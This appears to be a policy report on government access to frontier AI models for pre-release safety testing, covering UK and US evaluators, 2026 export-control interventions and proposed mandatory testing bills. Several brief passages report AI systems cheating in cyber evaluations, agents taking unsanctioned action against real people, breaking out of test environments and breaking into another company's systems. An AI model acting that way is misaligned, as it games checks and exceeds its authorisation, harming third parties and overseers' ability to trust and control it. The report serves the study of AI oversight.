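# Securing lasting government access to frontier AI models: mandatory testing before release and model sharing as a way to comply

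## What access government evaluators get, and what would make it last

A government evaluator is a public body that tests frontier AI models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The best-known evaluators are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both often test models before public release, though they mostly depend on developers to agree to this. Politicians in Britain, Australia and the United States are considering whether the law should require independent testing. Their proposals differ considerably in what developers would have to hand over, and to whom.

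### How an evaluation before release works

Evaluator access consists of the model version, permissions, information and working time that a developer gives an evaluator. This version often differs from the one customers will get. Developers train commercial models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters around them, and those safeguards make it harder to find out what the underlying model can do. A tester who asks a finished product for help with a nerve agent may learn only that it refuses. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) therefore lists, among the things testers need, a "helpful only" version of the model, which lacks the training to refuse, and the ability to switch safeguards on and off. In the United States, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements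 Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* (2026), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI.

The testers then look for particular kinds of harm. Cyber tests measure how well a model finds and exploits weaknesses in computer systems. Chemical and biological tests measure how much it could help someone trying to cause harm with chemical or biological agents. Loss-of-control tests examine whether a model can carry out long sequences of actions in ways that might limit human oversight. Other testers attack the safeguards to see how much effort it takes to get round them.

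Automated testing is the cheapest method. The model answers a bank of questions, and another language model marks the answers against a rubric that experts wrote. To test cyber skills, UK AISI often gives the model software tools and scores it on whether it finds a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Human experts also probe models by hand, either working through a criminal scenario step by step or starting from an open goal such as making a lot of money. Human uplift studies are the slowest method. They compare people who use the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

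In 2024 UK AISI was piloting these methods in tiers. Automated tests took one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. A worrying result would trigger another week or two of partly manual work, and a large jump in capability could justify several weeks of expert probing. To save time, the institute writes up its planned experiments and drafts its report before the model arrives.

Evaluators give their findings to government and to the developer, ideally early enough to change the product. In Britain, the findings also go to national security partners and international counterparts, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. In November 2026, UK AISI wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that current safety techniques had significant limitations and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for substantially more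 capable systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

The AI Security Institute's evaluations do not certify models as safe. The institute considered the science too young for anyone to do so based on an outside evaluation, and techUK (2024), a British technology trade association, described the institute's results as early warnings of potential harm. Newer models have made the tests harder to run and interpret. In July 2026 the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It later disclosed that, during a routine cyber test, AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. An evaluator that tests models with reduced safeguards could therefore cause accidents, which gives developers a legitimate reason to ask who will handle their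 models.

### The three main evaluators

The British government founded UK AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, building on its Frontier AI Taskforce, which the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* describes as the first state body dedicated to the safety of advanced AI. It took its present name in February 2025. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in a statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), that it now has more than 100 technical specialists, and in a written answer to an MP, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that it had tested over 30 models by April 2026. UK AISI's role is advisory. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no power to block a release and no legal power to make a company share a model.

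The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute after a 2023 executive order, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. The institute announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Its role, too, is advisory. NIST describes the agreements as a way to share information and encourage voluntary product improvements.

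Unlike the government evaluators in London and Washington, the EU AI Office regulates developers as well as evaluating their models. It is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. In May 2024, when the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* compared the new public bodies, the office had a mandate to evaluate frontier models but was still setting itself up.

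### Why governments want to test before release, and test for themselves

Before releasing a model, a developer can retrain it, strengthen its filters, limit who gets access or delay the release. After release, the developer has fewer options, and how many remain depends on the form of release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep patching it, though customers, including any attackers, can already use its capabilities. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model, and anyone can copy them. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, calls such models difficult to control once released. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises evidence that some cannot reliably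 be recalled after being widely copied. Testing those models after release can inform the public's defences, but it cannot lead to a fix in the copies people already have.

Still, a model can pose dangers before its release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that AI agents have already broken out of test environments, and it wants controls on training and internal use as well. An evaluator that sees a model only in the weeks before launch may miss months of use by the developer's own staff. UK AISI suggested in 2024 that a more sophisticated regime would test a model at intervals throughout its life, such as when it passes the previous best during training or when a later update gives it new tools.

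Private testing firms could do much of the technical work, but a public evaluator can add knowledge that governments do not share widely. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that working out how a model might contribute to an attack often requires highly sensitive information about specific routes to harm and the people likely to try them. A state body can build that information into its tests. CAISI's agreements support testing in classified environments, and specialists from across the US government may take part through its TRAINS Taskforce, which focuses on AI and national security. Developers cannot run those tests themselves because they lack the intelligence agencies' information. UK AISI keeps its detailed methods confidential so that nobody can game them, and it publishes only selected results, so outsiders have to take part of its work on trust.

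### What durable access means

Access is durable if it continues despite a change of mind by the developer, pressure from another government (such as the developer's own), or a change of administration in the evaluator's country. Events in 2025 and 2026 tested access against all three.

In early September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a restricted group of partners without first giving it to UK AISI, the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic gave no public reason at the time. The company could have changed its mind about sharing models, or US government restrictions could have been behind the decision. In June the government had temporarily restricted foreign access to two earlier Anthropic models. Anthropic also told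 the institute that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, according to a letter from UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*. An evaluator denied access may not know whether the company or a foreign state is responsible, and the remedy depends on which it is.

Later that month, it became public that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard carried as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Access returned after 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, but the two companies had launched new models on 22 September, two days before the request became public. Even a short interruption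 can therefore last through the whole period when testing could change a product. In October Narayan told Parliament that ministers had been working with the developers and the US government to "retain access", and that UK AISI was now testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Diplomacy worked this time, but it gave the UK nothing it could invoke if access were interrupted again.

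The American evaluator kept its access through the change of administration in January 2025, but on altered terms. Officials renegotiated the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the new president's AI plan, and observers expected the institute to move from safety to speeding up AI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* recounts that it kept testing, though the administration reportedly pushed out one new director after four days. The access is at least as likely to have survived because the White House came to want the testing as because the arrangement was sturdy. Nothing in the public descriptions of the agreements suggests that either side would otherwise have been obliged to continue.

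### Four arrangements, in order of legal force

The weakest arrangement is a voluntary agreement, under which a developer shares models but can withdraw without legal penalty. A compliance route makes sharing the model with the government evaluator one of several accepted ways to meet a legal requirement, so a developer that declines must comply another way. An inspection power is a legal power to demand information or model access at any time, even if the developer isn't planning a release. A pre-release testing requirement bars a developer from releasing a covered model until it has been tested.

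Inspection powers and pre-release testing requirements are hard levers, meaning that they create a legal duty to give access and penalise refusal. The compliance route is a soft lever, meaning that it rewards sharing, or counts it towards a legal requirement, but leaves the developer another lawful choice. A testing requirement ranks above an inspection power because it applies to every covered release without an official having to decide to use it. An inspection power can go unused for years, especially if using it would annoy an ally.

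Britain still relies on voluntary cooperation. At the end of November 2026, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister was asking companies to be transparent and offering them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation. Australia has announced plans to require frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluation of their models, with significant penalties for breaking the rules. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that ministers have yet to publish draft legislation or say which models they plan to cover.

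A law can strictly require testing without involving a government evaluator. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft US bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. Developers would test their own models, and private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review them and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. Testing would be legally binding, but as described, the bill would give CAISI only reports about models and no right to access the models themselves.

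Whether access is legally required is also separate from how good it is. CAISI gets models with their safeguards removed under voluntary agreements. A badly drafted duty could give evaluators much less, such as the finished product with its filters on, a few days before launch, with nobody from the developer available to answer questions. UK AISI considers regular technical discussions with the staff who know a model best important, but a statute can more easily require those staff to attend than to be candid.

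That worry divides people who agree that testing matters. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* opposes making UK AISI a regulator, arguing that this would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in 2024 that the voluntary approach was failing to give proper assurance of safety and that new statutory powers should replace it. The British MPs' committee has tried to satisfy both concerns by proposing a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, that would hold the powers of compulsion while the institute supplies the technical evidence. Australia's plan divides the work similarly. Separation should help, but only up to a point, since a developer's engineers would know that what they told the testers could soon reach the regulator.

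## Voluntary agreements and the pressure behind them

### What a testing agreement contains

The American agreements are the best documented of the voluntary arrangements, though officials have described them publicly without releasing the texts. CAISI signs them for the government. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has made CAISI the AI industry's main government contact for testing commercial systems. A spokesperson told Axios that the deals with Anthropic and OpenAI are now based on updated memoranda of understanding. Such memoranda usually record what the parties intend without being legally enforceable.

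The 2024 agreements gave the institute access to each company's "major new models" before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The renegotiated versions, and the three newer agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and targeted research. Each company decides whether to change anything in response to the findings.

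Several of the terms that matter most are not public. NIST's announcement doesn't say who decides whether a model counts as major, how long before launch the developer must share the model, which version it must share, or how much notice either side must give before withdrawing. A developer could call a significant upgrade a minor update and release it untested, and outsiders couldn't tell whether that broke the agreement.

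The parties also decide whether to publish test results. The 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service. CAISI published some results, including an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose open weights it could test without an agreement, but it later stopped publishing them. Members of Congress began asking why in August 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

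Britain's arrangements are no firmer. The government signed non-binding memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, which set out broad cooperation but do not entitle UK AISI to access a particular model by a particular date.

### From Bletchley to wider coverage

Voluntary testing started badly. In November 2023 Britain hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where governments and leading developers agreed to work together on testing new models before and after release. The agreement was political and had no legal force, so companies that had endorsed testing in public could put it off without consequence. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not given UK AISI early access to their newest models, and that Google DeepMind had come closest.

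Coverage had improved a great deal by the spring of 2026, when CAISI and UK AISI had each tested dozens of models. Both governments also helped test Anthropic's Fable 5 before its launch in June. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the model's safeguards.

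The number of models tested doesn't show how many others were released without testing. Meta, for instance, was not among the five companies with announced CAISI agreements in May. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from goodwill, because by the summer of 2026 developers had reason to think that not cooperating closely with the US government could keep them from launching a product.

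### Executive Order 14409 and the August framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gave agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how good frontier models are at cyber operations, set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models reach that level after consulting other officials.

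Under that framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The two can also choose those partners together. The order provides for the protection of confidential information and intellectual property.

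The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered three would still comply with the order. The period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, not to the public, which could give testers more time before a public launch. An earlier draft set the window at 90 days, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports, and the White House postponed a signing ceremony in May over worries about American competitiveness.

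The order covers fewer risks than the CAISI agreements. Its benchmarks measure only cyber capability, not chemical and biological risks or loss of control. Commerce, acting through NIST, has only a consulting role. Mingyan Liu objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), written for the Federation of American Scientists, that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. She proposes that federally funded research centres assess models independently and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

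On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework, which invites developers to submit models for cybersecurity tests before wide release. An official said agencies had met the order's deadline and were discussing next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House did not disclose the document, the metrics or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). On 10 September CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so outsiders cannot tell whether it adds anything to the order or how it fits with CAISI's existing agreements.

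The administration next gave the main role to private auditors. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the president's preferred term for AI), a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). After meeting with officials in early December, the companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026). None of the reported commitments requires a company to share a model with government evaluators.

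By November, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear that this will lead the centre to soften its findings for political reasons. Others think it could bring the centre more attention and money.

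### The interventions of June 2026

Ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two of the most capable American models. These were Fable 5, which Anthropic had released widely, and Mythos 5, a more restricted model with strong cyber capabilities. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick at 5:21 pm on 12 June requiring a licence to supply either model abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

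The letter did not specify the government's concern. Anthropic understood it to be a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and argued that the method had found only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The government maintained that it had acted on its own assessment. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) adds that there was no interagency review and that Kessler said none was required.

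Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal provisions cited in Lutnick's letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

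Commerce often uses these "is-informed" letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter applied to every foreigner in the world, though it was issued under a rule written for a short list of countries.

It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a prompt and gets a reply, but never sees the weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it a considerable stretch to treat that exchange as a "release" of the technology. Commerce could answer that access allows distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on many of another model's answers. But the regulations exclude compiled software from the rule on releases to foreigners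 inside the United States, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and a bill to give it power over remote access was pending in Congress.

One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June. Three days later Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether. A court may therefore never rule on whether the directive was lawful.

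The government had no comparable legal instrument behind its request to OpenAI. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked the company to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. This was the US government's first such request before a launch. OpenAI agreed and called the arrangement voluntary, according to Fortune (2026). In a memo quoted in a CNN story carried by Hiru News, chief executive Sam Altman told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer" and that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach.

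OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more widely on 9 July, after government testing and talks with its executives. The White House would not call this a clearance. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that companies alone decide the timing and scope of their releases.

### How free developers are to refuse

Under Executive Order 14409, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a licensing or preclearance requirement. This is weaker than the ban on mandatory licensing that the same official described. A later clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department relied on such powers when it wrote to Anthropic. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that believed the government had kept its model too long or leaked its secrets would have to sue under some other law.

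Kessler was more direct than the White House about what might happen if a developer refused. Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the pathway in the order. A developer can still legally refuse testing, but it has to weigh the chance that a letter will arrive the evening after its launch. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, describes the result as a de facto licensing scheme in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*.

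Some evidence suggests that this threat influenced OpenAI. Its request came about two weeks after Anthropic's letter, and a source claimed that the government had cautioned it against releasing the model without approval, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*. OpenAI says it went along with the government in the hope of a broader release within weeks and a repeatable process for later models. It may have cooperated willingly and also been influenced by what happened to Anthropic.

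In July the pressure seemed to extend to developers' choice of customers. CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the administration was deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the White House still called participation voluntary.

This kind of pressure has serious weaknesses as a way to secure lasting access. Export controls limit who may use a model, but they give CAISI no right to test it. If a developer refused to share a model, the government could threaten its foreign sales to bargain for access, but it couldn't require the developer to provide the model, let alone a version without safeguards or access to the staff who understand it.

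Cooperation didn't protect Anthropic either. The US government took part in testing Fable 5's safeguards for weeks, then restricted the model within days of its launch. Other developers may conclude that giving the government early access brings no reward, and some may worry that it could hurt them. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that another part of the Commerce Department handled assessments, and pointed to CAISI. Nothing on the public record shows that CAISI's voluntary tests produced the case against Anthropic, but a developer's lawyers would be bound to ask whether future test results could produce one against their client.

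Pressure of this kind also lasts only as long as officials want to apply it. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that by the end of June David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, was warning publicly that restricting access to the best American models would undercut the president's strategy. A future administration might agree with him. UK AISI cannot count on American pressure at all, since Washington asked developers in September to withhold models from it.

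Anthropic holds that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. A developer that has been subjected to a power the government improvised may come to prefer one set out in law.

### Speed and candour, but no remedy

The best argument for voluntary access is that it already exists. CAISI was testing models while proposals in Congress for compulsory testing had yet to become law. Agreements are also easier to change than statutes. According to NIST, CAISI drafted its own agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with rapid advances in AI. Officials could also renegotiate the older ones when the government's priorities changed. A statute written in 2024 that named particular risks or tests might already need amending.

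Supporters also expect a willing developer to be more open. CAISI's access to models without safeguards supports this view, and private evaluators can get even more access. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, including the testing organisations METR and Apollo Research. Depending on the evaluation, the assessors can see model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the responsible engineers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

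However, this is weaker evidence for candour than it looks. OpenAI opened up after its agents had broken into another company's systems, and it linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord. Nobody has compared similar developers sharing under an agreement and under a legal duty, which would settle the matter. UK AISI's view that frank technical conversations matter most is credible and is a good reason to draft a duty carefully, but it doesn't show that developers would stop talking if the law required them to share.

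The main argument against relying on agreements is that developers choose what to share and when. The Congressional Research Service warns that coverage could have gaps if major developers decline to take part, the government defines covered models too narrowly, or reviews are too short to find the risks. It also identifies drawbacks for developers that take part, including more probing questions about a model's design and training data, and the storage of sensitive details on federal systems that hackers might target. Only companies that cooperate face these drawbacks. Developers that have something to hide or are in a close race with a rival have the most reason to decline.

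Over two years, each of the three leading developers weakened or worked around its own safety commitments, according to ARI, and no external standard stopped them. Those commitments covered the companies' internal practices rather than government testing, so the comparison is imperfect. But the refusals after Bletchley followed the same pattern, and UK AISI had no legal remedy for them, or when it missed out on Mythos 5.1 two years later.

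Voluntary agreements do not appear to commit the government to much either. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Associated Press found that, as of November 2026, it had lacked a permanent director for months and was no longer publishing its research. Even OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A developer could honour its agreement in full and still have no assurance that anyone would test its models properly or publish the results.

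## Mandatory testing before release

If testing before release is mandatory, developers cannot refuse it. Legislators and companies have drafted this requirement in very different ways, and some versions that sound strict would let a developer release a model that had failed every test.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced in September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers of the largest models to take part. A developer could not deploy a model without participating and handing over what the department requests. But the bill sets no pass mark, and it does not require the department to finish testing before the developer deploys the model. Its wording is therefore looser than Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would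 push federal oversight into frontier AI* suggests when it describes the bill as forcing developers to submit models for testing before they reach the market.

### Six choices in drafting the duty

Drafters of a mandatory testing law must decide which models it covers, what counts as release, what developers must hand over, who does the testing, what happens after a bad result, and how to penalize developers that refuse. A mistake on one of these points can make the law ineffective even if the others are well drafted.

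The Hawley-Blumenthal bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations. A compute threshold is easy to apply because developers know roughly how much computing power a training run will use before they start it. But compute is a rough guide to danger, and it becomes less reliable over time. Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing power, and some capability comes from letting a finished model work longer on each problem, which a training total does not include. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it in a joint resolution that became law, which is about as hard as passing another bill.

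A capability threshold fits the risk better but is circular, since somebody has to test a model to find out whether the law requires testing it. A threshold based on the developer's size could miss a dangerous model built by a well-funded start-up that hasn't earned anything yet. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, for example, reserves its fullest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way (Sexton, 2026), proposes defining frontier models by both training volume and capability. Models trained with enough compute could then get a quick screening to find out which ones need a full evaluation.

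The next choice is what counts as release. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, a developer deploys a model when it gives anyone outside the company access, including by publishing the weights. That would cover a trial with a few trusted partners but not the company's own use of the model. This gap is growing more important. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes advocates' concern that AI systems do more and more of their developers' work autonomously. In a September 2026 letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

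The bill gives officials some power over unreleased models. A company becomes a covered developer once it takes steps to start a training run, so officials could demand materials long before a launch. They could fine a company that refused, but they couldn't stop one that complied from using an untested model on its own systems.

Developers change their models constantly, which makes it hard to decide when an update needs a new review. Requiring one for every change would delay security fixes along with new capabilities, but if only new models required review, developers could avoid it by describing a large upgrade as an update. The American AI Security Act, a House bill introduced in November 2026, would require another review before a developer deploys a model with substantial modifications, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. It isn't obvious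 how that would apply to an old model that gets new software tools, which might make it far more capable without changing its weights.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let officials request a model's underlying code, training data and weights, the software that runs it, and detailed information about its training and architecture. With enough skilled staff and hardware, an evaluator that held the weights could remove the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. It would also hold some of the most valuable files in the industry, which foreign intelligence services would want to steal. Officials would get these materials only "on request", so a department that wanted to avoid trouble could ask for very little.

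The House bill would give the NSA access to the model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* calls this "full access". In practice, much would depend on regulations the Commerce Department would have to write.

The proposals differ most visibly on who should test. The Senate bill would give the job to the Energy Department, the House bill to the NSA, and OpenAI's proposal to CAISI, while others rely on private firms. Josh Gottheimer, the Democratic congressman behind the House bill, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. ARI says no independent private market for this work exists yet, and wants the government to do it first and gradually hand over tasks if a market develops. Private firms may be less exposed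 to pressure from the White House, as Sexton points out, but the developers they audit would pay them.

The United States has only about five frontier developers, which weakens the case for building a private testing industry. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) argues that with so few companies to assess, government testing could be quicker to set up and more independent than private testing. Government testing would also do more to secure lasting access, because the government would handle the models itself.

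A bad test result can lead to anything from a private report to a ban, so the law needs to specify what counts as bad, who decides, and how a developer can get a restriction lifted. A vague standard gives officials too much discretion, but a very demanding one may never apply. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a catastrophe, meaning over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or losses above $1 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Officials would find it hard to prove that a model posed an imminent risk if nobody outside the company had used it.

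A testing mandate also needs a penalty for developers that refuse to comply. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets a fine of at least $1 million for each day of a violation, with no stated maximum. A developer that launched 30 days early would owe at least $30 million. A small company might not survive that fine, but a leading company might be willing to pay it to beat a rival to market.

### Three strengths of duty

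Testing duties can be divided into three kinds by how much they restrict release. Under a test-and-report duty, the developer must submit its model and the evaluator reports what it finds, but the developer can release the model whatever the result. Under a waiting duty, the developer must hold the model back until testing is finished or a review deadline passes. Under an approval duty, the developer may release the model only if an authority agrees.

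All three duties would give the evaluator access. A government that mainly wants to know what frontier models can do could learn most of that from a test-and-report duty, provided the model arrives early enough. The stronger duties give it more time and control over the release, but a developer that could lose a launch over one test result has more reason to dispute the method, send lawyers to technical meetings and share only what it must.

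The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is closest to a test-and-report duty, despite its ban on deployment and its heavy fines. A developer that cooperated fully and received a terrible report could still release its model. This seems deliberate, since the bill's stated purpose is to give Congress evidence for later rules. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including any licensing requirements. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

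The bill's very broad list of risks is also less alarming because there is no pass mark. The bill asks the department to collect data on the likelihood of a "loss-of-control scenario", which includes any case where a system behaves contrary to its instructions. It also lists significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. Nobody can measure most of this by testing a model for a few weeks. If Congress later turned the programme into an approval system without narrowing the definitions, officials could find grounds to block almost any model.

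In "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI", which Khan comments on, OpenAI proposed on 2 June 2026 that the most capable models should have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a model. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

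Khan compares this arrangement to a well-funded government "red team", a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, combined with a disclosure requirement. She thinks it would work for most risks. A company that ignored a published warning would risk its reputation and, if something went wrong, a lawsuit. But she points out that holding a company liable after a biological attack would not undo the attack. Her criticism is convincing for the worst cases, where a developer might also lack the money to pay for the damage. Still, OpenAI's design would secure access fairly well, because it would turn an agreement that companies can leave into a condition of every major launch.

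The American AI Security Act would make developers wait for a government review before releasing a model, and it comes close to requiring approval. The NSA would have 30 days to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and it could extend the review once by another 30 days. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. If the government didn't finish the review in time, the developer could release the model.

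Third Way's memo is the clearest case for an approval duty. Sexton would keep any model that fails its review off the market, though he wants decisions to block or release a model to be time-limited and as reversible as possible. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first, and evaluation would continue after release. A temporary block is easier to justify on uncertain evidence than a permanent one, because the developer can fix the problem and resubmit the model. The memo leaves open how long a block would last, how often officials could renew it, and what evidence they would need. Without limits on renewal, officials could keep a model off the market indefinitely by renewing short blocks.

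In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, under which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed. Under the draft bill it circulated that autumn, the Commerce Department would instead have to ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia to halt a model, and no other part of the government could suspend one. Private evaluators, not CAISI, would do the testing. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill.

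The FRONTIER Act would require developers of the largest models to disclose details of those models, plan for severe risks and report safety incidents to the government. Government-licensed private auditors, called independent verification organisations, would check the developers' work. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model, even during development. The Act would not require testing before release, however, and Sexton objects that nobody, public or private, would have to decide before a launch whether the model should go ahead.

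### Where the American proposals stand

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed any of these bills. Legisletter's *S. 2938* records only one action on the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Gottheimer announced the American AI Security Act in September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. It has gone to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee. Bills that have not become law when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

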